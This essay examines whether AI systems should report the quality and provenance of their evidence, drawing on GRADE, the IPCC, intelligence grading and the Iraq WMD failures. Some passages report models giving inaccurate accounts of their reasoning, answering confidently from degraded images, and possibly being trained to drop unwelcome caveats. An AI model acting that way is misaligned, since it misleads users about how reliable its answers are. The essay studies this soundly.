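# Should AI systems report the quality and provenance of the evidence behind their answers?

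## What does it mean to report the quality and provenance of evidence?

When an AI system answers a question, it can also report the evidence behind its answer, such as a blurred photograph, a three-year-old report, or five news articles that all copy one source. This matters because the same answer can rest on very different evidence. Suppose two people photograph the label on a bottle of tablets and ask an AI system how strong the tablets are. The first photograph clearly shows "20 mg". In the second, glare hides the number, but the name of the drug is legible, and 20 mg is the strength that pharmacies sell most. The system tells both people, "These are 20 mg tablets." Both replies may well be true, but the first is read from the label, while the second is a guess based on the most common strength. The second person can't tell from the reply that it is a guess, although another photograph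 would settle the matter.

### How evidence gets into an answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by producing one short piece of text at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. Many systems built on these models also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents from the web or a private collection and add them to the model's input.

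So evidence can reach the model in three ways. The user can supply it, as with the photographs, or the system can retrieve it. It can also come from training, in which case no document is present when the model answers, only the traces that earlier documents left in the model.

Claims that a model produces from training are the hardest to trace. In *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran focus groups on health information with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public. The paper lists users' inability to trace where the text came from among the features that set language models apart from older sources. A sentence produced from training lacks the authors, affiliations and citations that come with a journal article. It also has no date, so a reader can't easily tell when a conclusion is out of date.

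A single answer can draw on more than one of the three routes. In the glare photograph, the drug's name came from the image and the strength came from training. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) describes a model as already having a distribution over possible answers when outside evidence arrives, so a retrieved page or a user's remark reweights that distribution rather than simply replacing it. A citation doesn't establish which route mattered, because a model can answer from training memory and cite a passage that had little influence on the answer. *ProvenAI* (2026), a framework for tracing evidence through retrieval systems, therefore distinguishes the evidence an answer cites from the evidence that influenced it.

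### Quality, provenance and disclosure

Evidence quality is how well a piece of evidence supports a conclusion, given its clarity, completeness, age, method and source. It depends on the conclusion, so the glare photograph is poor evidence of the tablets' strength but good evidence of the drug's name.

Provenance is where a piece of evidence came from and who handled it before it reached the system. In *PROV-DM*, the web standards body W3C's data model for recording provenance, the term covers the people, activities and things involved in producing an item. These are recorded so that someone can judge the item's quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

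*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), a study of how language models weigh conflicting reports, defines useful terms for the chain. A source is the original observer, and a record is the observation the source produced. A relay is a messenger that passes the record on faithfully without observing anything new. The lineage is the whole path from the record to the final report. Much of what retrieval fetches from the web comes from relays.

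An evidence disclosure is a statement to the reader about the quality or provenance of the evidence behind an answer. For example, an AI system might write, "I could read the drug's name but not the number; 20 mg is the most common strength." A link alone is a minimal disclosure, because it identifies the page the answer relied on but not where that page got its facts.

A claim of good provenance is only more text, which anyone can type. Kawada and Kellis therefore distinguish three kinds of provenance. Claimed provenance is any statement in a message about its own origin. Role-based provenance is the message's slot in the conversation, such as the user's turn or a tool's output. Authenticated provenance is established by something outside the text, such as a cryptographic tag that the message's writer has no key to produce. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing advice from language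 models in industrial plants, applies the same idea. It would have a test system keep trusted plant data separate from retrieved documents, user-entered context, stale values and unsupported assertions by the model, regardless of how the model describes their trustworthiness.

### What can be wrong with a piece of evidence

*ICD 203*, a directive on analytic standards for the US intelligence agencies, asks analysts to describe what affects the quality of their sources, including accuracy, completeness, possible deception, and age. Similar defects occur in the material that AI systems work from, and some are much easier to see than others.

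A degraded input is an image, recording or document that has lost needed detail through blur, glare, noise, cropping or compression. The loss is usually visible. Incomplete evidence is harder to notice, because what remains may be clear. In some of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the reported value is visible but part of the identifier is missing. Similarly, a photograph of a gas meter may show the reading clearly but cut off the serial number needed to tell whose meter it is.

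Outdated evidence was once sound. A three-year-old page listing a shop's opening hours may have no flaw except its age, and it may not show a date. Secondhand evidence reports what someone else observed or wrote. It may be accurate, but if it leaves out a qualification, only someone who has seen the original will know.

Lack of independence is a defect in a collection of sources. Five articles can each be clear, complete and recent, and the defect appears only when someone traces them all to one press release. Manipulated evidence is probably the hardest to catch, because whoever forged it wanted it to look real. Often the most a system can honestly report is that it cannot rule out forgery.

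### Confidence is a separate matter

Confidence is the probability that a system attaches to its answer, and calibration is how closely that probability matches the share of answers that prove right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated system gives at 70%, about 70% are correct. Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't show where the evidence behind an answer came from or how good it is.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about the fact itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the underlying knowledge. In one of their examples, a forensic expert testifies in court that the chance of a random person matching a DNA sample is one in ten million. That figure expresses direct uncertainty. The indirect uncertainty is about how far to believe the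 figure, which depends on the size and quality of the database behind it and on whether anything contaminated the sample. The *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool*, a checklist for research meant to inform policy, has separate headings for disclosing uncertainties and for stating evidence quality.

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) drew a closely related distinction in *The Weight of Arguments*. He observed that a new piece of evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but either way it gives the conclusion a more substantial basis. He called that basis the "weight" of the argument, and admitted he was unsure how much importance to attach to it. Hill (2019) gives a modern example with two urns of black and white balls. Someone has drawn two balls from the first urn, putting each back, and one was black. They have drawn a million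 from the second, and half were black. They might reasonably put the chance of black on the next draw at one half for both urns, but they have far more evidence for the second estimate.

The difference shows when something new comes in. Say that one treatment has worked in 7 trials out of 10 and another in 700 out of 1,000. If the observed share serves as the estimate, both have a success rate of 70%. Now let each treatment fail ten more times in a row:

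$$\frac{7}{10}=70\% \;\rightarrow\; \frac{7}{20}=35\% \qquad\qquad \frac{700}{1000}=70\% \;\rightarrow\; \frac{700}{1010}\approx 69\%$$

The same bad run halves the first estimate but barely changes the second, and a reader told only "70%" could not have known which to expect.

Philosophers disagree about how to represent the weight of evidence behind a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* sets out the case for replacing the single number with a set of numbers. On this view, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, but anything from 0 to 1 for a coin of unknown bias. Defenders of the single number reply that their framework already represents weight by how far the number would move on new evidence, a property called resilience. A range can also be wide for reasons other than a lack of evidence, such as when two equally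 reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin leans. For someone reading an AI system's answer, this dispute matters less than the fact, accepted by both sides, that a reader can't tell from "50%" alone whether it is based on a hundred tosses, no tosses, or two witnesses who contradict each other.

The quality of evidence depends on more than its weight. Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, describes weight as the quantity of relevant evidence in an argument's premises, and more evidence does not make up for a bad method. If a manufacturer selected a thousand trials out of two thousand and left out the unfavorable ones, the evidence would prove little despite the large number of trials.

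Confidence and evidence quality should still move together. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) ask that a model's confidence before it answers match its chance of answering correctly from the available evidence, and that this confidence change whenever the evidence changes that chance. They call this evidence-state calibration, and they brought several models closer to it through further training. A system with this property would report lower confidence for the photograph with glare than for the sharp one, which would be better than giving two identical replies. But if it reported only "60%", the owner of the bottle would know only to be careful. The system would also have to mention the glare for the owner to know that moving the lamp would fix the problem.

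### Why copies do not add up

Sources are independent when their reports rest on separate observations rather than all descending from one. Ignoring this can cause a large error, so the effect is worth calculating. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio, so one report makes them 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

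If two more people each looked for themselves and report the same thing, their reports multiply the odds by four again, and then again. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, given that the first one existed. Their ratio is 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing:

$$\text{independent: } 4\times4\times4=64 \;\rightarrow\; \tfrac{64}{65}\approx 98.5\% \qquad\qquad \text{copied: } 4\times1\times1=4 \;\rightarrow\; \tfrac{4}{5}=80\%$$

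An answer that treats the copies as three witnesses thus puts the chance of error at 1.5% when it is really 20%.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out the general condition. The starting case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a follower's agreement is worth nothing once the guru's opinion is known. Goldman then shows that the copying need not be so slavish. Write $H$ for the claim, $X$ for the first party's belief in it and $Y$ for the second's. The second belief adds nothing whenever

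$$P(Y \mid X, H) = P(Y \mid X, \text{not-}H)$$

that is, whenever the second party is just as likely to go along with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. A website that reprints 40% of an agency's stories, with no regard to whether they are true, meets this condition as fully as one that reprints them all. Partial independence does count for something. Imagine a newspaper that telephones a witness before it reprints, and so ends up running 90% of the agency's true stories and 45% of its false ones. Its agreement has a ratio of 2, which takes the odds from 4 to 1 up to 8 to 1, or about 89%.

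Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The multiplication is valid if its premise holds, so the practical question is how often people copy a claim regardless of whether it is true. An editor who has learned which agencies to trust exercises some judgment, which can carry information. *Belief dependence* (2019) bases the test on predictability instead. If it was certain in advance that two thinkers, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of them holding it alone. Twenty sites that automatically print an agency's feed would count as one on that test too.

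Readers do not, on their own, discount sources that all rely on the same evidence. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion that rested on a single primary source as in one that several independent sources supported. A reader who sees five links under an answer may likewise treat them as five independent sources, even if all five pages quote the same press release. A system that has fetched the pages may be better placed than the reader to notice this.

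### Noticing, using and telling

For a reader to learn about a defect in the evidence, an AI system needs three separate abilities: noticing the defect, using it, and telling the reader about it. The system notices a defect if it can identify it, for example when asked directly whether the number on a label is legible. It uses the defect if its answer changes as a result, so that it no longer answers simply "20 mg" when glare obscures the number in the photograph. It tells the reader if it mentions the glare.

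A model that can judge the quality of evidence often doesn't use that judgment when it answers. Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models pairs of conflicting sources with unequal track records, then swapped the records to see whether the models switched sides. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap changed its choices by zero percentage points. The change was 100 points for GPT-6 Sol, which identified the better source every time. Kawada and Kellis found models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it, but adopted the same answer in 93 to 100% of cases on logic problems when it was presented as outside evidence.

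What a system says about its evidence can differ from what it noticed and from how it used the evidence. When Kawada and Kellis changed a model's answer by intervening on its internal workings, its stated verdict on the evidence could change afterwards to match the new answer. A system may also drop a weak source without saying so, which improves the answer but leaves the reader unwarned if they later find the same source elsewhere. Or it may add "the image may be unclear" to every photograph it receives. A developer can require such a warning, but a model that does not detect glare can comply only by giving it to everyone, so people with sharp photographs get the same reply as people with spoiled ones.

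## How do scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts disclose the quality of their evidence?

Scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts all have to tell readers when evidence is weak. A warning that appears on everything is useless, whether it comes from them or from an AI system, so each profession has developed rules for varying its warnings with the evidence. Medicine has the most detailed rules. Newsrooms and intelligence agencies have looser rules but more experience with sources who may be lying.

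### Rating the evidence for a medical treatment

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating how certain a body of medical evidence is. Reviewers rate the evidence for one outcome at a time, such as deaths or days in hospital, across all the studies that measured it. Over 20 years, GRADE's developers published so many guidance papers that the advice became disorganized and partly out of date, as Guyatt (2025) acknowledges in *Why Core GRADE is needed*. In 2025 the medical journal *BMJ* published a shorter version, Core GRADE, in seven parts.

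GRADE rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*, a systematic review that uses GRADE, reprints the definitions. A high rating means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, while a very low rating means they think the true effect is likely to differ substantially from it.

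In GRADE, the design of the studies sets the starting rating. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike in other respects, and the evidence starts at high. In an observational study, patients or their doctors decide, and the people who took the treatment may have been healthier to begin with, so the evidence starts at low. Older evidence hierarchies ranked studies almost entirely by design. GRADE's users also consider five reasons for lowering the rating, which *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists as risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias.

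Suppose that six randomized trials, with 1,800 patients in total, tested an asthma drug. Over a year, 10% of the patients without the drug went into hospital, against 7% of those who took it. That is 30 fewer admissions per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of plausible true effects) from 49 fewer to 5 fewer. The reviewers decided in advance that 10 fewer per 1,000 is the smallest reduction patients would care about. They would then work through the evidence like this:

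| Step | What the reviewers ask | What they find | Certainty so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | Did chance decide who got the drug? | Yes, in all six trials | High |
| Risk of bias | Could the trials' methods have distorted the result? | In four trials, with 70% of the statistical weight, the doctors who decided on admission knew who was taking the drug | Moderate |
| Imprecision | Does the interval cross the threshold that matters? | Yes, it includes reductions smaller than 10 per 1,000 | Low |
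| Inconsistency | Do the trials disagree for no known reason? | No, all six found a similar reduction | Low |
| Indirectness | Do the patients, treatment and outcome match the question? | Yes, the trials and the question both concern adults | Low |
| Publication bias | Might unfavorable trials be missing? | Every registered trial has reported its results | Low |

Whether reviewers lower a rating for risk of bias depends on how much of the evidence comes from flawed trials. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, suggest that such trials dominate when they carry at least 55% of the weight or, on a stricter threshold, more than 65%. If the sounder trials carry a substantial share of the weight, reviewers compare the two groups' results. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, six flawed trials suggested that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, while three sound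 ones suggested 1.0 day. The reviewers used only the sound trials and did not lower the rating. If the two groups had agreed, the reviewers would have used all nine trials, because flawed methods sometimes still give the right answer.

The likely direction of the bias matters too. In the asthma trials, doctors who believed in the drug may have been slower to admit patients taking it, which would exaggerate the benefit. If the bias had probably worked against the drug, the true benefit would be at least as large as the trials found, and the reviewers would have had no reason to lower the rating.

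The drop for imprecision depends on the claim. If the reviewers had asked only whether the drug reduces admissions at all, they would have kept the rating at moderate, since the whole interval lies on one side of zero. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) pairs each level with a standard wording. A treatment "improves" an outcome at high certainty, "likely improves" it at moderate and "may improve" it at low. At very low, reviewers write that they are very uncertain. So from the same six trials, the reviewers would write that the drug likely reduces admissions and may reduce them by an amount patients care about. If the question were about children, they might lower the rating again for indirectness, even though the trials were the same.

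When the interval around an estimate includes both an important benefit and an important harm, reviewers usually lower the certainty rating by two levels. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels), the best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Guyatt and colleagues suggest testing such a result against the wording that goes with each possible rating. Here, "likely reduces deaths" would mislead readers, so the rating should be low.

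Publication bias is hard to detect because the evidence for it is in studies that were never published or were misreported. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had been positive. Someone reading the journals would therefore have found 48 favorable trials out of 51, whereas the FDA counted 38 out of 74. Reviewers can seldom make this comparison, so they call publication bias either "undetected" or "strongly suspected". They have grounds for suspicion when all the trials are small and a manufacturer paid for them.

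Reviewers can also raise the rating of evidence from well-conducted observational studies when the effect is large, because hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to produce such an effect. The rating can rise one level if the risk at least doubles or halves, and two levels if it changes at least fivefold. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs, which is enough to raise that evidence from low to moderate.

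Reviewers may also raise the rating when a larger dose goes with a larger effect, although this pattern can mislead. Several studies linked heavier coffee drinking to more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee. The full version of GRADE also lets reviewers raise a rating when any remaining differences between the groups would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

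### Do independent raters agree?

GRADE leaves a lot to judgment, so two people can reach different ratings. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) trained 25 people and had them rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of students rose from 0.31 by impression to 0.66 with GRADE. Members of the group that develops GRADE agreed with each other no more than the students did when rating by impression (0.27), but their agreement rose to 0.72 with GRADE.

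*From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) found weaker agreement when experienced reviewers graded three of their own reviews. On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, overall ratings scored 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. In the third, the two raters agreed 58% of the time. Precision caused the most trouble, partly because many clinical fields have no accepted threshold for an important effect. The raters also disagreed about when to use "very low", which some reserved for questions with no evidence at all. GRADE seems to be fairly reliable when raters have trained together and agreed on their thresholds in advance, and much less so otherwise. Agreement can vary even within one project. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, it averaged 0.75 but ranged from 0.5 to 1.0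 across pairs of reviewers.

The 2025 series sets some thresholds but leaves others open. Reviewers have classed a study as at high risk of bias after one bad item, two out of seven, or three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues think one or two is reasonable but doubt that anyone will find the right number, because no one knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias. They ask reviewers to state which threshold they used and why. Readers who would have chosen a different threshold can then see which step to change, which they couldn't do from a rating of "low" alone.

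A formal rating can also make weak evidence look reliable. In a letter responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed*, one reader complained that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies.

### Flags on scans and laboratory samples

Reviewers assign a GRADE rating at the end of a review that may take months. Hospitals must also disclose the quality of evidence for individual patients, often within the hour, using short routine flags.

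If a patient moves in the scanner, the radiologist may write that motion limits the study and could hide a small lesion. The American College of Radiology asks its members to name anything that may reduce an examination's accuracy. Its reporting system for mammograms has an "incomplete" category for when the radiologist needs more images before giving an assessment, and standard wording for dense breast tissue, which can hide tumors. Since September 2024, US mammography clinics have had to tell every patient whether her breasts are dense, because a clear result is less reassuring if the breasts are dense.

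Medical laboratories also flag spoiled samples. Red blood cells hold far more potassium than the fluid around them, so if they burst while a nurse is drawing the blood, the potassium reading comes out too high, and a doctor might treat the patient for a problem that doesn't exist. Burst cells also tint the fluid red. The analyzer measures the tint, and above a set limit the laboratory withholds the potassium result or adds a warning, and asks for a new sample. Under the Bethesda System, the standard for reporting cervical smears, laboratories also report whether the sample was good enough to examine and, if it wasn't, why.

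These flags are useful because the doctor learns from them specifically what went wrong, which result it affects and how to fix it. Burst cells, for example, spoil the potassium reading but usually leave the sodium reading usable. Similarly, the owner of the tablets would learn how to fix the problem if a system mentioned the glare.

### Evidence and agreement in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, rates its findings under a scheme from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which it kept for its Sixth Assessment Report. Report authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. They may then use both ratings to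 assign a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from very low to very high.

Likelihood has its own scale, with seven terms that run from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability. If authors state a likelihood with no confidence level, their confidence in it should be high or very high. An outsider could easily miss that "very likely" with no confidence level in an IPCC report therefore also implies that the evidence is good.

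Authors may not use "about as likely as not", which covers 33–66%, to mean that they don't know. When they know too little to give a probability, they report only the state of the evidence and the level of agreement. This distinguishes a probability of about one half from an unknown one, like the two coins in the debate over imprecise probabilities, one known to be fair and the other of unknown bias.

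Each chapter must also contain a "traceable account", a description of the evidence behind a finding and how the authors weighed it. The guidance suggests that each author write down their own estimate before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

The scheme has no formula for converting evidence and agreement into a confidence level, so two teams could read the same studies and choose different levels. Readers can check the choice mainly through the traceable account, but that is in the chapter, so people who read only the summary won't see it.

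### Attribution in the news

Reporters attribute claims to their sources and leave readers to judge the evidence, which reporters seldom rate themselves. The news agency Reuters tells its journalists in its handbook to give a source for every statement that isn't an established fact or clearly in the public domain. It ranks a Reuters journalist at the scene as the best source, and it prefers named sources to unnamed ones because named people are responsible for what they say.

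When a journalist writes "police said", readers know who is responsible if the claim is wrong and can allow for the police's interest in the matter. The phrase doesn't show how the police know, since the spokesperson may have been at the scene or may be reading from a colleague's notes. This kind of attribution identifies the journalist's immediate source, but usually not where that source got the information.

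Sources can also negotiate how much readers learn about them. Under the Associated Press's definitions, a reporter may name a source who speaks "on the record". A source "on background" usually agrees to be described by position, such as "a senior official in the finance ministry". On "deep background", the reporter may use the information but not attribute it to anyone, so readers learn nothing about its source.

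The Associated Press lets reporters use an unnamed source only under three conditions. The material must be information, not opinion or speculation, and vital to the story. The reporter must have no other way of getting it. The source must be reliable and in a position to know. A manager has to know who the source is and approve the use, and the story should explain why the person wanted anonymity. Reuters rejects descriptions as vague as "informed sources" and tells its journalists to negotiate for more precise ones.

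In December 2015, The New York Times relied on unnamed officials to report that one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, had written openly on social media about supporting violent jihad. The messages were actually private. The following March, the paper tightened its rules to require a top editor's approval for any story whose central fact came from unnamed sources.

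Readers can't check an anonymous source, so they have to trust that an editor has. They also can't tell whether several anonymous sources are independent. For example, "two people familiar with the matter" may both have read the same memo.

When reporters can't check a claim, they often write that they "could not independently verify" it. The phrase is common in war reporting, where armies keep journalists away from the fighting. Readers learn that the claim rests on someone's word, but not whether the reporter tried to check it, what prevented a check, or how plausible the claim is. Reporters may use the same words for a casualty figure from a ministry that has often lied and for one from a hospital that has always been accurate.

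Reuters often uses a more specific version for video. It may write that it confirmed the location by matching buildings and roads to satellite images, but could not confirm the date. The reader then knows that the footage shows the right town but may be a year old.

In May 2004 the New York Times published an editors' note saying that some of its articles on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction had included "insufficiently qualified" claims by Iraqi exiles. US officials had often confirmed the exiles' accounts, which seemed to provide a second source, but the same exiles had sometimes misled those officials. The agencies that advised the officials had a grading system designed to prevent this.

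### Grading the source and the information separately

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code around the time of the Second World War, and NATO forces still use versions of it. An officer gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the credibility of the information.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
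| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter grade for the source and the number grade for the information are separate because good sources make mistakes and bad ones are sometimes right. If a usually accurate agent reports a tank column on a road that aerial photographs show is empty, the report might get B5. The same report from a stranger might get F1 if the photographs show the tanks. F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgment, not that the source or information is bad, and a new source normally starts at F. Some companies sell ratings of whole news sites, which correspond to the letter without the number.

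In practice, people find it hard to assign the two grades independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) found that most ratings from US Army exercises paired a letter with the matching number, such as B with 2 or C with 3. When the grades match in this way, a reader learns little more from both than from one.

The code also has a gap that mattered in Iraq. The letter describes the person who delivered the report, who may be reliable but repeating what an unreliable friend told them. The value of a 1 depends on how independent the "other sources" are, which the officer has to establish separately.

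### How the caveats about Iraq's weapons disappeared

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer sought asylum in Germany and told its intelligence service that he had worked on trucks equipped to make biological weapons. The Americans code-named him "Curveball". The Germans would not let US agencies question him but passed on accounts of what he had told them. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him. In October 2002 the US agencies stated with high confidence in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons.

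The US WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to investigate the failure, reported in 2005 that this judgment rested almost entirely on Curveball. The estimate did not make that clear. A US official who met him in 2000 worried that he had a drinking problem, and in the fall of 2002 a German officer warned a CIA counterpart that he might be a fabricator. These doubts did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell, who described the trucks to the UN Security Council in February 2003, citing an eyewitness and three supporting sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled one of those three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004, and in 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made the story up.

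Almost 100 reports from one man still count as one source. The commission found the same problem in the president's daily briefings, whose "drumbeat of repetition" gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

British officials did not clearly tell the public about the limits of their intelligence on Iraq's weapons. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for ministers, described the intelligence as "sporadic and patchy". In September the government published a dossier drawn from the committee's work, and Prime Minister Tony Blair told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The Butler Review, a British official inquiry, concluded in 2004 that leaving the committee's warnings unclear in the dossier was a serious weakness. Readers may have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer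 than it was.

The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The analysts took this to mean short-range battlefield weapons, but neither their assessment nor the dossier included that detail. Some newspapers presented the claim as a threat to British bases in Cyprus. The review concluded that the committee should not have used the claim without explaining what analysts thought it referred to.

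The review also re-examined Britain's main human sources after the war. The intelligence service had withdrawn one source's reports as unreliable. Another source had relied on a sub-source whose information was by then in serious doubt, an example of the gap in the Admiralty code. Two sources were still considered reliable, and their reports had been less alarming than the rest.

The American agencies also published a version of their estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared it with the classified text in 2004 and found that it left out many of the qualifications. The classified text began its main finding with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs. The public text dropped "We judge that" and so presented an opinion as a fact.

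### The American rules since then

The US intelligence agencies have had common analytic standards since 2007, with the main revision in 2015, according to *Objectivity*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), is a directive known as ICD 203 that requires analysts to distinguish between what the intelligence shows, what they assume, and what they conclude. They must also explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong.

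Intelligence analysts express likelihood using one of seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence describes the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. They would write that an attack is unlikely, and then, in a separate sentence, that their confidence is low because the judgment depends on one source with secondhand access.

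A companion directive, ICD 206 (ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), deals with the sources themselves. Analysts cite the most original source they can suitably use, so readers can trace a chain of reports back toward its start. A "source descriptor" explains what affects that source's quality, such as its access, motives or possible bias. Analysts take descriptors for secret sources from the original report, and if they substantially change one, they must indicate the change and explain why. This rule is meant to keep caveats from getting weaker with each rewrite.

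ODNI also strongly encourages a "source summary statement" about the evidence as a whole. It should cover the sources' strengths and weaknesses, which matter most to the main judgments, and which corroborate or conflict with each other. Readers of an honest statement of this kind in 2002 would have learned that the judgment on germ weapons depended on one man whom US agencies had been unable to question.

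The rules have exceptions. Agencies remove the sourcing information before they release an assessment to the public. They may have good reason to protect their sources, but the public gets the conclusion without the evidence, which is close to what went wrong in 2002. In a crisis, analysts may also send out an assessment without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days, though someone may have acted on it by then.

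In December 2024 ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial data. According to Federal News Network, the standard also covers services that use AI.

### Which rules depend on an accountable person?

Scientists and intelligence analysts try to keep the quality of the evidence separate from the claim it supports. GRADE's users report certainty next to the size of the effect, IPCC authors separate confidence from likelihood, and analysts using the Admiralty code rate the source's reliability with a letter and the information's credibility with a number. Reporters describe the source but usually leave readers to judge both the quality of the evidence and the claim.

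Different fields define the same terms differently. "Likely" means 66–100% in an IPCC report and 55–80% in a US intelligence assessment. In a GRADE summary, it means moderate certainty, with no percentage attached. An AI system that summarizes documents from all three and keeps the word "likely" will mislead readers unless it explains what the word means in each.

Caveats are most easily lost when they sit apart from the claim, in a chapter, a footnote or the ninth paragraph of a news story. GRADE's standard wording puts the caveat in the verb, so anyone who copies "the drug may reduce admissions" copies the caveat too. Someone can still edit it out, as happened to "we judge", but they have to do so deliberately.

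Some of these practices could be automated. An analyzer already flags burst blood cells without anyone's judgment. Software could report that a photograph is blurred, that a page is three years old or that five articles share a paragraph, and a reader could check each of these. A system could also give its reasons for calling a study weak, so that the reader can look at the study and disagree.

Other practices depend on someone who has to answer for the judgment. Reviewers who use GRADE choose its thresholds, sign the review and face critics. An officer who rates an agent's reliability as B has followed that agent's reports and must answer for the rating if the next one is false. ICD 203 requires annual training and regular reviews of analysts' work, and it provides an ombuds, an independent official to whom analysts can complain about political pressure. "A senior official told the newspaper"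 is worth believing only because an editor knows the official's name and the newspaper would suffer if the story were false. An AI system can write the same sentence or assign a B without any of these safeguards.

Accountability can also discourage disclosure when the wrong people enforce it. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that US intelligence staff are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. An analyst might therefore leave out a caveat that a superior doesn't want to read. Similarly, a developer that wants to please its customers may train a model to leave out caveats they don't want to read.

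## Do models notice and report degraded images, audio and documents?

Vision-language models can often detect that an image is too degraded to answer from, but they seldom say so unless the question gives them a way to. Otherwise they tend to answer as confidently as they would from a clear image. The most detailed experiments use small models that anyone can download. Larger commercial models handle degraded images better, but they too have described images when none were provided.

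### How detail is lost before the model answers

A photograph can lose detail when someone takes it, because a hand shakes, the room is dark or a lamp reflects off the label. A messaging app may then compress the file and blur the small print. The AI system often shrinks the picture too, which users are less likely to know about. A vision-language model cuts an image into patches and converts them into image tokens, the numerical units that it processes alongside the words of the question. More tokens need more computing, so developers cap the image size or the number of tokens. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tested six commercial models that scaled down any image above their size limits, which ranged from 1.2 megapixels for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 16.9 for GPT-6.1 Terra.

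A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has 12 megapixels. Shrinking it to 1.2 megapixels divides each side by about 3.2, so letters that were 30 pixels tall become about 9 pixels tall. Some of the experiments below used images of about 0.2 megapixels, which would make those letters about 4 pixels tall and unreadable. The user still has the sharp original and may not know that the model received a worse copy.

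Degraded input doesn't make the reply less fluent, because a blurred patch becomes tokens like any other and the model goes on producing likely text. If the picture doesn't settle the answer, the model can fall back on what is usual, as it did when glare hid the strength of the tablets. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked what the cows in a picture were eating. The correct answer was grain, but the model kept answering "hay" as the picture got blurrier, and its explanation moved from what it could see to the general fact that cows eat hay.

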